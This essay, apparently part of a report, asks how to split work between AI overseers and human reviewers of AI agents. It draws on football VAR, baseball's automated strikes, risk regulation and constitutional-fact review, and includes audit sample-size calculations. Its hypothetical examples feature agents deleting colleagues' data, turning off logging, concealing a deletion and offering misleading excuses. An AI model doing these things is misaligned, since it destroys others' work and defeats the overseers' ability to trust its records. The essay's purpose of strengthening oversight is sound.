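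Assigning humans and AI the tasks each does best is not enough. EDPS calls relying on this division the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was supposed to handle routine adjustments while the pilots handled unusual situations. The pilots had too little training and information to override the software when it failed, and two aircraft crashed.

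The fact-norm split separates some tasks better than others. A human who decides whether agents may delete tables in use can write that rule without reading an overseer's report on any incident. But a human who reviews findings for clear error is supervising a machine, which is the role criticized in the argument. Judging an escalated case falls in between, because the human decides on the norm but learns nearly everything about the case from the overseer.

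Changing the order of work would separate the tasks further. The human could decide, before seeing the overseer's finding about what the agent knew, that the deletion was acceptable if the agent did not know the table was in use and unacceptable if it did. The finding would then determine which answer applied, without influencing either. This works only for circumstances the human thinks of in advance, and a case may need a human because something unexpected happened. In those cases, the human should read the original log entries before the overseer's account of them.

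Checks on the facts could change in a similar way. In the random sample proposed earlier, people would do the whole task themselves before opening the overseer's findings, then compare the two. This would also keep their investigative skills in use.

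## Institutions that already divide the work this way

Professional football gives some parts of a decision to machines and keeps others for people. At top matches, a video assistant referee (VAR) watches the footage and helps the referee correct serious mistakes. The International Football Association Board (IFAB) sets out the procedure in its *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026).

The referee must first decide as if there were no video assistant referee (VAR). The VAR then checks the footage of every possible goal, penalty and straight red card, so no team has to request a check. The referee changes the decision only if the footage shows a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the officials missed. This resembles clear-error review, except that the referee makes both the original decision and the final one.

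In football, the referee can usually rely on the video assistant referee's description for factual decisions, such as whether the ball went out of play, but should watch the replay on a pitchside screen for subjective ones, such as how forceful a tackle was. Officials should generally use slow motion only to establish facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge a tackle's intensity. Slow motion can presumably make a tackle look worse than it was. An AI overseer's minute-by-minute timeline could similarly make an agent's conduct look worse to the human judging it.

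### Offside: a measured position and a judged offense

The offside rule contains both kinds of question. A player in the other team's half is in an offside position if any part of their body except the arms is closer to that team's goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Being in that position is an offense only if the player becomes involved in play, for example by touching the ball, blocking an opponent's view or making "an obvious action which clearly impacts" an opponent's ability to play it.

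Machines now help measure offside position. According to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026), the system for the 2026 tournament alerts officials when a player is more than 10 cm offside, compared with 50 cm for the 2022 system. FIFA, football's world governing body, limits the system to measuring position, so it does not determine whether a player who never touched the ball interfered with an opponent.

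A disallowed goal from November 2025 turned entirely on interference. Liverpool's captain, Virgil van Dijk, headed the ball into Manchester City's goal while his teammate Andrew Robertson, who was offside and close to the goalkeeper, ducked under it. The officials on the pitch decided that Robertson's movement could have affected the goalkeeper, and the VAR agreed. BBC Sport's *Panel split over disallowed Liverpool goal at Man City* explains how the five-member panel that reviews major Premier League decisions later voted:

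| Panel members | Was the decision on the pitch wrong? | Was it clearly and obviously wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |

The panel therefore found, by three votes to two on each question, that the goal should have stood and that the VAR was right not to intervene. One member cast the deciding vote on both. Liverpool would have had an equalizer under de novo review, but the goal remained disallowed under the deferential test.

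BBC Sport's *Robertson row shows the problems VAR can never fix* argues that either decision was defensible. Sky Sports' *Liverpool disallowed goal vs Man City* reports that Liverpool's manager compared the incident with a winning goal City had scored at Wolves the season before. The head of the referees' body saw a "clear difference" between the two. The Premier League explained that, in the earlier match, City's Bernardo Silva was out of the goalkeeper's line of vision and to his side when a teammate headed the ball. Both decisions applied the same law, but measuring the players' positions could not have shown whether the decisions were consistent.

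The season's figures suggest that the judgments cause most of the errors. BBC Sport's *Every VAR Error* (2026), which draws on the panel's data, lists 25 VAR errors in 2025–26, up from 18 the season before. All 25 concerned fouls or handballs rather than offside positions. The panel also found 29 mistakes on the pitch that were not clear enough for the VAR to correct, including two about interference by an offside player. The lack of position errors is encouraging, although the panel may have had no better measurement to check the positions against.

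Football could make interference measurable too. A 2025 Sky Sports analysis, republished by Radio Royal, considers a rule that would disallow any goal if an attacker was offside in the area between the goalposts. The rule would end many arguments, but it would also disallow a fine goal from 25 yards because a teammate was standing a few yards ahead of the scorer.

The football protocol shows that people can accept a machine's finding on one part of a rule and still decide the other part themselves. But offside position is a matter of geometry, so the protocol's success is little evidence that an AI overseer can determine what an agent knew. The protocol also defers to the first decision on interference, whereas under the fact-norm split a human would decide that question afresh. Deference is easier to justify when the first decision-maker is a human referee than when it is an AI.

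### Baseball: redefining a strike so that a machine can find it

Baseball changed a standard to make it measurable. When a batter doesn't swing, the pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, and otherwise a ball. An umpire makes the initial call. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball (MLB) has let the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge it, and the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system then makes the final call. Each team starts with two challenges and can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice, according to Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site.

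FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* compares the old definition of the strike zone with the new one. The old zone ran from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants. Both limits depended on the batter's stance, so a batter who crouched had a lower zone. The new zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's measured height, regardless of stance. For a 6-foot batter, that is from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

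The zone also changed from a three-dimensional space to a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. Previously, a pitch was a strike if any part of the ball passed over any part of the plate at the right height. One reader of the FanGraphs article recalled that a three-dimensional zone had counted as strikes some pitches that most observers thought should be balls, such as those that brushed a corner and ended up in the dirt. If so, a machine that applied the written rule literally would have departed from the rule as people understood it.

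SABR (2026), the Society for American Baseball Research, quotes MLB's Do-Hyoung Park as saying that the zone "is definitionally changing". But the old definition is not the only point of comparison, because umpires had never followed it exactly. FanGraphs therefore measured the zone that they actually called, drawing its edge where a pitch had a 50% chance of being a strike. It compared the opening weeks of 2025 and 2026, up to April 25 each year:

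| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the called zone, 6-foot batter | 3 ft 5.5 in | 3 ft 4.5 in |
| Bottom of the called zone, 6-foot batter | 1 ft 6 in | 1 ft 5.5 in |
| Area of the called zone, 6-foot batter | 454 sq in | 439 sq in |
| Share of fastballs up to 4 inches above the new upper limit that were called strikes | 54.3% | 40.8% |

The strike zone probably shrank by 8 to 22 square inches, or 2% to 5%. The challenges themselves explain little of this, because the zone was almost the same size when FanGraphs changed every challenged call back to the umpire's original decision. The umpires had changed how they called pitches, apparently in response to the new definition. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) counted only 4.35 challenges a game over the full season, so the machine affected many more pitches than the few that were challenged.

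Some of the umpires' unwritten leniency also seems to be disappearing. They used to call a smaller strike zone when the batter had two strikes and a third would end the turn. In 2026 the zone shrank by 8% when the batter had no strikes but by only 1% when the batter had two, so the difference narrowed. FanGraphs is confident that this effect exists but not about its size. The leniency resembles the benefit of the doubt that people seemed to give in the experiment with the four codes.

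The new definition also changed how umpire accuracy is judged. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, umpire accuracy reached a record 92.83% in 2025. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) announced that the site would grade umpires against the machine's zone from 2026, because it regarded the challenge system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". An umpire could therefore get a different score for making the same calls on the same pitches. The system can still misjudge where the ball went, but its zone is now correct by definition.

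The smaller zone's effect on the results of games is less clear. NBC Sports' *Players say MLB’s robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* reported that batters drew walks, which they earn after four balls, in 9.8% of their turns during the first month. Over a full season, that would be the highest rate since 1950, but walks are usually more common in cold spring weather, and players disagreed about the cause.

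Baseball supports the claim that automating a finding can change the norm. MLB was entitled to make that change, and it did so openly after years of tests in the minor leagues. A software team could change a norm without noticing. Suppose it replaces "don't delete tables in use" with "don't delete tables that someone has opened in the past week", so that an overseer can check the log. A colleague who returns from two weeks' leave may find that a half-finished project is no longer protected. Someone with authority over the norm should therefore approve the measurable version before the team adopts it.

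The challenge system also lets the losing party contest a call, an option AI monitoring usually lacks. Players won 54% of their challenges over the season, with catchers winning 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. These figures do not measure how often umpires are wrong, because players choose to challenge calls they think are wrong. A company could give employees a few challenges to an overseer's findings and let them keep each challenge they win. This would help only employees who knew about the finding. Baseball also cannot show whether people would catch a machine's mistakes, because nobody reviews the machine that checks the umpire.

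### Separating science from policy

Most AI oversight has fewer written rules and slower feedback than games do. The same is true of toxic chemical regulation, where a cancer may appear decades after exposure. Regulators also have the closest precedent for separating questions of fact from questions about norms.

In the early 1980s, critics suspected US agencies of slanting their scientific findings to fit the decisions they wanted to make. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm a substance does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Assessors determine whether the substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with dose, and how much of the substance reaches people. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk.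 Managers weigh that risk against economic, political and technical considerations.

The Red Book recommended a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but it opposed moving assessment into a separate institution. People sometimes misremember it as calling for scientists and officials to be kept apart. Its committee recognized that assessment involves more than science. For example, toxicologists have to decide whether benign tumors in rats count as evidence of a cancer risk to people, which is a choice about inductive risk. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to settle them beforehand in written guidelines.

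The Council's 1996 report focused on a different weakness, which was that a scientifically sound assessment could answer the wrong question. Suppose assessors calculate an average adult's risk of cancer from an incinerator, but the people living nearby are worried about children with asthma. A more precise calculation would not help them. The report recommended that officials and affected people help frame the question and keep discussing the analysis as it develops.

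By 2009, delay had become a serious problem too. The Environmental Protection Agency had been working on an assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s. The Council's third report advised agencies to start with the options for reducing a risk, then plan an assessment detailed enough to choose between them. It said officials could help plan the assessment but should not steer its results. The report also criticized the unstated assumption that a chemical poses no risk if nobody has studied it properly. A company makes a similar assumption when it treats an incident as harmless because its overseer did not escalate it.

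The Council kept the distinction between assessment and management throughout, but it gave officials and the public more to do before the assessment began. This supports a version of the fact-norm split in which humans frame the AI overseer's question and approve its standing assumptions, then leave it to reach its own findings. The evidence is the experience of expert committees, and nobody ran the same agency both ways to compare the results. Planning may also matter less in AI oversight, because an overseer asked the wrong question can quickly start again.

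### A queue that cannot reject anyone

A proposed system for distributing humanitarian aid instead divides the work by the consequences of a mistake. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that scores and ranks households on seven ethical criteria and plans how to spend a limited budget. The model "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. A person weights the criteria, can veto the model's suggestions and makes the final decision.

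The rule responds to a record of serious errors. Nowak cites a program in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households and missed 53% of those it was supposed to reach. A family that wrongly receives aid will appear in the program's records, but a family wrongly rejected may never come to anyone's attention.

This arrangement does not leave facts to the model and norms to people. The model applies ethical criteria whenever it ranks two families, so it does much of the evaluation, though a person has chosen the weights. But it cannot make the most harmful kind of decision alone. An AI overseer could similarly be allowed to recommend closing an investigation but not to close one.

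However, even when a system is banned from rejecting anyone, the order of the queue can determine who gets help. With 10,000 households in the queue and enough money for 3,000, reviewers who start at the top and stop when the money runs out will leave 7,000 households with nothing, although the system has rejected none of them. Reviewers would therefore have to examine some households from the bottom as well.

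Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population, whose 104 million responses followed preferences that Nowak had fixed in advance and hidden from the model. The model passed all sixteen planned checks, so it can recover preferences of the kind Nowak planted. Nowak also compared the model's household scores with a standard measure of food consumption in four real surveys, and they agreed fairly well in three. But that measure is one of the inputs to the scores, so some of the agreement was built in. Nowak acknowledges that real preferences can't be checked against a known answer, so the tests cannot show that the resulting ranking would be fair. The tests also don't show whether human reviewers would correct a bad ranking.

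### Where judges draw the line

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports on three focus groups held in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. The judges wanted to keep evaluative judgment human, as the fact-norm split does. But those who discussed trial courts wanted to keep fact-finding human too, even though the split borrows from judges' own practice.

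One participant said a trial judge could not rely on AI to set out the facts, because the facts may depend on who is telling the truth. A judge who mostly hears cases like that put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary". Participants were more willing to let AI set out the facts on appeal, where another court has already found them. One complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of the facts, the law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write that part.

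The judges would thus let AI describe facts that a person has already found, whereas the fact-norm split has AI find the facts and a person accept them. Their main reason depends on watching witnesses, so it is weaker when the evidence is an agent's transcript and there may be no witness. They also thought that losing parties accept a result more easily when a person has listened to them. Being heard by a person might matter to the colleague who lost the table, though it would not matter to an AI agent.

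The judges also drew the line differently depending on the stakes. Some could imagine AI resolving small claims entirely, including the evaluative part. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a used car with sending someone to prison or taking children into care. Another was happy for AI to handle extensions of time, because mistakes there are reversible. One participant thought people might insist that a human decide whether to remove children from their families, even if AI made better decisions.

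These opinions come from a small group, only one of whom sat in a county court, and do not show how well AI would do the work. Several participants had tried AI tools and found serious mistakes, such as invented citations, which may be less common in newer systems. The judges also had a personal interest in the answer. One feared that nobody would take the job if AI made it less enjoyable.

Some participants wanted better evidence. One imagined giving AI assistance to a random half of all judges and seeing whether fewer of their decisions went to appeal. Others objected that this could take 500 years to produce enough data. A company could run a comparable test of an AI overseer in a few days by staging incidents.

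## Which facts humans should decide for themselves

The British judges who would let AI settle a small claim were much less willing to let it decide a case that could send someone to prison. American appeals courts also treat some facts as too important to leave to the first decision-maker. They normally defer to a trial judge's findings, but they sometimes decide a fact for themselves when a constitutional right depends on it. Lawyers call this constitutional-fact review.

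### A review of a loudspeaker

The best-known modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviewed an unconventional loudspeaker, the Bose 901, and wrote that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge treated the company as a public figure, so Bose had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the magazine acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

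Arnold Seligson, the engineer who supervised the listening test, testified for almost six days. He had heard the sound move back and forth along the wall between the speakers, and he insisted that "about the room" described that movement. The judge did not believe that an intelligent man would read the phrase that way. He concluded that Seligson had known the phrase was inaccurate when the article appeared, and Bose won about $115,000.

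An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court agreed. Two years earlier, in *Pullman-Standard*, the justices had called intent a pure question of fact, and they accepted in *Bose* that what someone knew is naturally a fact too. But they held that appellate judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice. That finding determines whether the Constitution protects what someone published, and judges cannot leave it to a factfinder. The Court added that no single definition captures "reckless disregard", so judges have to work out its limits case by case.

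This independent review is narrower than a new trial. Appellate judges need only examine the evidence about actual malice, and they can leave the trial judge's assessment of witnesses in place. The Supreme Court accepted that Seligson's explanation was not believable, but rejecting an explanation does not prove the opposite. Seligson might have chosen a poor phrase in 1970 and refused to admit the mistake years later. The Court observed that, under the trial judge's reasoning, anyone who used a wrong word might be liable, because an intelligent speaker must have known it was wrong.

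An AI overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose someone asks the cleanup agent why it deleted a table that a colleague was using, and it replies that "clean up" obviously meant every table. The overseer might infer from this poor excuse that the agent had known the table was in use. A human following *Bose* would accept that the agent gave the excuse and that it is poor, then decide independently whether the record shows that the agent knew the table was in use when it deleted it.

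Justice William Rehnquist dissented, noting that appeals courts defer to findings about state of mind even in criminal cases, where the burden of proof is heavier. He doubted that judges with only a transcript would do better than a trial judge who had watched Seligson testify for days. He also thought the demanding standard of proof already protected the press. His point about watching the witness has little force when the evidence is an agent's transcript.

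Monaghan cites a brief in the *Bose* case reporting that 71% of defendants' appeals after trials involving actual malice led to reversals. Trial courts may have made many mistakes, or appellate judges may have favored the press. The figure alone doesn't show which, because nobody had an independent answer to compare with either court's. A company whose reviewers often overturned an overseer's findings would likewise be unable to tell whether the overseer or the reviewers were at fault, unless some of the cases were staged and had known answers.

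### Facts that give an official power

An older doctrine concerns jurisdictional facts, the facts on which a decision-maker's own authority depends. The Federal Judicial Center's *Crowell v. Benson (1932)* recounts the accident behind the leading American case. Joe Knudsen worked on Charles Benson's barge on the Mobile River in Alabama until Benson fired him for improperly cutting an expensive steel cable. On July 4, 1927, Knudsen returned to splice the cable, and a piece of equipment fell on his leg.

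Federal law entitled maritime workers to compensation for injuries on the job, even if the employer was not at fault. Letus Crowell, a deputy commissioner at the agency that handled these claims, found that Knudsen was Benson's employee when he was injured and awarded him compensation. A federal judge heard the evidence afresh and found that Knudsen was not Benson's employee.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision. It allowed the commissioner to settle most facts, such as how an injury happened and how serious it was. But the compensation law applied only if the injured person was an employee and the injury happened on navigable waters, and Congress's constitutional power to impose this liability depended on the same two facts. A commissioner who could decide those facts conclusively could extend his own authority by finding that both conditions were met. Where fundamental rights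 depend on the facts, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "finality as to facts becomes in effect finality in law". The judge could therefore take new evidence and did not have to give the commissioner's finding any weight.

Justice Louis Brandeis objected that Congress had not authorized a second trial. The commissioner's record already contained 78 pages of evidence, mostly about Knudsen's employment, and the ruling allowed Benson to present entirely different evidence in court. The Supreme Court withdrew the requirement for a new record four years later and said in 1982 that later cases had undermined *Crowell*'s precise holding. But Redish and Gohl maintain in *The Wandering Doctrine of Constitutional Fact* (2017) that the decision's core survives. For example, people facing deportation can still have a court decide afresh whether they are US citizens.

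Courts in the United Kingdom and Singapore have a similar rule for "precedent facts", which must exist before an official may act. In a 1939 English case, a minister could approve the compulsory purchase of land only if it was not part of a park. The court decided for itself that the land was part of a park and held that the minister had no power to approve the purchase. When a law leaves a complicated assessment to an official, courts are more likely to ask only whether the official acted reasonably.

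The rule is strictest when an official interferes with someone's liberty. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, declined to decide for itself whether a man had entered the country by deception, because immigration officers had to weigh doubtful documents and statements that nobody could verify. It abandoned that approach three years later because an officer could detain and remove only someone who really was an illegal entrant, not someone the officer reasonably believed to be one. One of the two men in the later case won because the authorities had not proved deception. The other, who had claimed to be single although his wife was on the same flight, lost.

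A legislature can still exclude this kind of review if it does so clearly. Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted the stricter British approach in 1988 but held that it did not cover detention without trial under the Internal Security Act. Under the Act, detention depended on whether the president was "satisfied" that it was necessary, not on whether it actually was.

The wording of an oversight policy can make the same difference. Suppose a company may suspend an employee if its AI overseer "is satisfied" that she told an agent to destroy a colleague's data. A reviewer can do little more than check whether that conclusion was reasonable. If the policy allows suspension only when she actually gave the instruction, a human has to read the messages and decide whether she did. A policy should require a human to decide whenever a finding could lead to someone losing their job, even if the finding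 is purely factual, such as who sent a message.

### Is an AI overseer more like an agency or a court?

Redish and Gohl defend independent review of agencies' findings but think *Bose* was wrong to extend it to trial courts. An agency wants to carry out its mission vigorously, so it cannot be fully neutral about facts that limit its power. If the agency that wants to deport someone also makes the final decision on whether that person is a citizen, courts cannot protect citizens' rights. Federal trial judges have secure jobs and salaries, and they gain no power by finding that an author lied. Redish and Gohl therefore want appellate judges to correct trial judges' mistakes of law but defer to their findings of fact.

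Unrestricted fact review has another danger. *Fact Stripping* (Blocher and Garrett, 2023) describes recent cases in which the Supreme Court seemed to disregard the usual deference to trial courts' findings of fact. In 2022, the Court ruled for a high school football coach who had prayed after games, and saw no evidence that players would feel pressure to take part. The dissent replied that the trial court had found direct evidence of such pressure.

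People who are allowed to reopen any fact can choose the facts that suit the outcome they want. A manager who likes a productive agent might do this with an overseer's findings, so a company should specify in advance which facts humans will decide for themselves.

An AI overseer is more like an agency than a court if its developer also built the agent it examines. The developer chooses the overseer's training and instructions and can replace it if it raises too many alarms. If the overseer finds that the agent concealed a deletion, the developer might have to delay a release or might lose a customer. The developer could also bias the overseer without meaning to. Engineers will hear about false alarms because reviewers complain about them, but they may never learn about violations the overseer missed. If they keep adjusting the overseer in response to complaints, it may gradually become too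 lenient.

An overseer from another developer is closer to a court in its independence. It is still not fully independent, because the company using it may prefer a supplier whose product rarely finds problems.

When an AI overseer's developer has a stake in what it finds, people who do not answer to the developer should use the original records to decide whether the developer's agent hid something, whether the logs are complete, and whether an incident is serious enough to report to a customer. They do not need to review facts in which the developer has no obvious stake, such as the minute at which a command ran.

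### When the overseer finds nothing

"Nothing to report" is also a finding, and it determines whether a human sees the case. It works much like a jurisdictional fact. Crowell could award compensation only if Knudsen was an employee, and human reviewers can judge an agent's conduct only if the case reaches them. If the overseer's finding is final, it can also make a norm ineffective. For example, if a team forbids agents to delete other people's data without asking, and the overseer classes one such deletion as routine, nobody will enforce the rule against that deletion.

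The remedy in *Crowell* depended on Benson taking the commissioner's decision to court, and AI monitoring usually has no losing party to do that. Hughes also noted that few of the agency's thousands of cases seemed to involve disputes about jurisdiction, but in AI oversight, every case that the overseer clears involves a decision not to escalate.

A company can take part of this decision away from the overseer by treating some conditions for escalation as precedent facts. Whatever the overseer thought, simple software could refer to a human every case in which the log shows that an agent deleted someone else's data, turned off logging or used another agent's login. A rule that requires escalation when the overseer "considers the harm serious" would leave the decision to the overseer. But the software can check only conditions that someone has thought of, so the company would still need random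 checks.

### How much can a random audit establish?

Suppose reviewers choose 300 unescalated cases at random, work out what happened from the original logs, and agree with the overseer that none needed escalation. Let p be the true share of cases that the overseer wrongly clears. The chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

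(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

The error rate is therefore below about 1%. In a million unescalated cases, that still allows up to about 10,000 errors. Checking ten times as many cases reduces the limit to about a tenth:

| Cases checked with no error found | Error rate is below | Errors still possible in a million cases | Work at one hour per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 300 hours |
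| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 hours |

If the reviewers found one error among the 300 cases, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that they recognize every error. If they overlook one in five, finding none shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

An audit can look reassuring even when the overseer is useless. Suppose 100 of a million cases involve a real violation, and the overseer misses all of them. It has wrongly cleared 0.01% of cases, so an audit of 300 has a 97% chance of finding no errors, the same result a perfect overseer would get.

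A company has to stage violations to measure what share of them the overseer catches. If it stages 300 and the overseer escalates them all, the miss rate for violations of that kind is below about 1%. Agents may misbehave in ways the company has not thought to stage, so staged cases cannot replace the random audit.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases where errors would do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the million cases involve shared data. If reviewers check a random 300 of those and find no errors, the 20,000 could still contain up to about 200 errors. This check would provide no evidence about the other 980,000 cases, which need their own sample.

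### How closely should humans review the cases they see?

When a case does reach a human, one option is to give no deference to the original decision. Schlegel's *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions* explores the case for de novo review of every part of a ruling that a trial judge made with AI assistance, including findings of fact and decisions about evidence. The best argument is that the usual reasons for deference, such as a trial judge's ability to assess witnesses, may not apply to an AI system. Appellate judges also cannot normally inspect the system's training data, so they may be unable to detect a bias that came from it. Schlegel asks, "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" Measured accuracy is one possible reason, but a court without measurements would have trouble justifying deference.

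De novo review works badly when AI played only a small part. Suppose a judge watches a witness for six days, as in *Bose*, and uses AI only to arrange the exhibits by date. Appellate judges who never saw the witness would have to decide afresh whether to believe the testimony. The rule would also give trial judges a reason to hide their use of AI. Schlegel acknowledges that it would probably increase appellate courts' workload and could slow cases.

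Humans may be able to handle the workload in AI oversight, at least for escalated cases. OpenAI's monitoring produced roughly 1,000 alerts in five months. If each took an hour, one or two full-time reviewers could have investigated them all from scratch. A company with so few alerts has little need for clear-error review, because an AI overseer saves most of its work in the cases that never reach a human. Deferring to the overseer's factual findings becomes more useful if the company lowers its threshold to catch more violations, since fifty times as many alerts would take 50,000 hours to investigate.

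Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would instead vary the level of review. They write about US agencies that use AI to make regulations and must be able to explain their decisions to a court. They propose closer scrutiny when Congress has left the agency many value judgments, when AI did substantive analysis or drafting, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. One of their examples is a policy on shelter placements for pregnant teenage immigrants who arrive without a parent. Officials must choose between more and less restrictive care, and between quick release to relatives and slower vetting. AI that retrieved facts for the policy would need less scrutiny than AI that proposed how to make those trade-offs.

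This approach is strong because it looks for value judgments even in work that an agency might call factual. In AI oversight, a finding that an agent's summary was deceptive would get closer review than a finding about when the agent ran a command.

The paper is weaker on omissions. Orbea and Froude consider summaries and fact retrieval less worrying because users can check them. But a summary that left out the colleague's connection would get light review because it would contain no obvious value judgment.

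A third proposal sets the level of review by the type of decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, divides the work of government agencies into three types:

- **Routine decisions in large numbers**, such as disability claims, apply fairly definite criteria to individual cases. Caputo thinks AI could improve these considerably.
- **Technical rules**, such as air quality standards, combine scientific evidence with policy judgments. AI can make the evidence easier to follow, but it cannot remove scientific uncertainty.
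- **Choices between competing values**, such as privacy and security, need democratic approval. AI should explain the options and leave the decision to people.

Caputo's main concern about the value choices is "values laundering", in which an AI system makes a contested choice look like a neutral technical result. Officials may welcome this because it lets them blame the machine for an unpopular decision.

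Caputo proposes "deference to audit" for the technical part of an agency's work with AI. Courts would presume that this part was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification. People could still challenge a decision by identifying a specific flaw in the system.

The best argument for deference to audit is that an audit examines the whole system, so it could find the repeated errors that light review of individual cases misses. The agency would also have to give notice of any update that materially changed the results. In AI oversight, this would cover an update that raised the threshold for a "serious" loss from four hours to six. Caputo warns that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share its blind spots. The same risk exists when a developer audits its own overseer.

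Caputo's scheme has trouble with routine decisions that contain an unnoticed value judgment. The question of whether losing three hours' work is serious looks routine because the overseer applies one criterion to thousands of similar incidents. Auditors might confirm that the overseer applies the criterion consistently without asking who chose the threshold. Caputo would require agencies to record value-laden settings and explain how they chose them, but agencies can do this only for settings they know about.

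If the overseer decides which type a case belongs to, it can keep a difficult case away from humans by calling it routine. People should therefore define the types in advance, and the random audit should include cases the overseer called routine to check that it classified them correctly.
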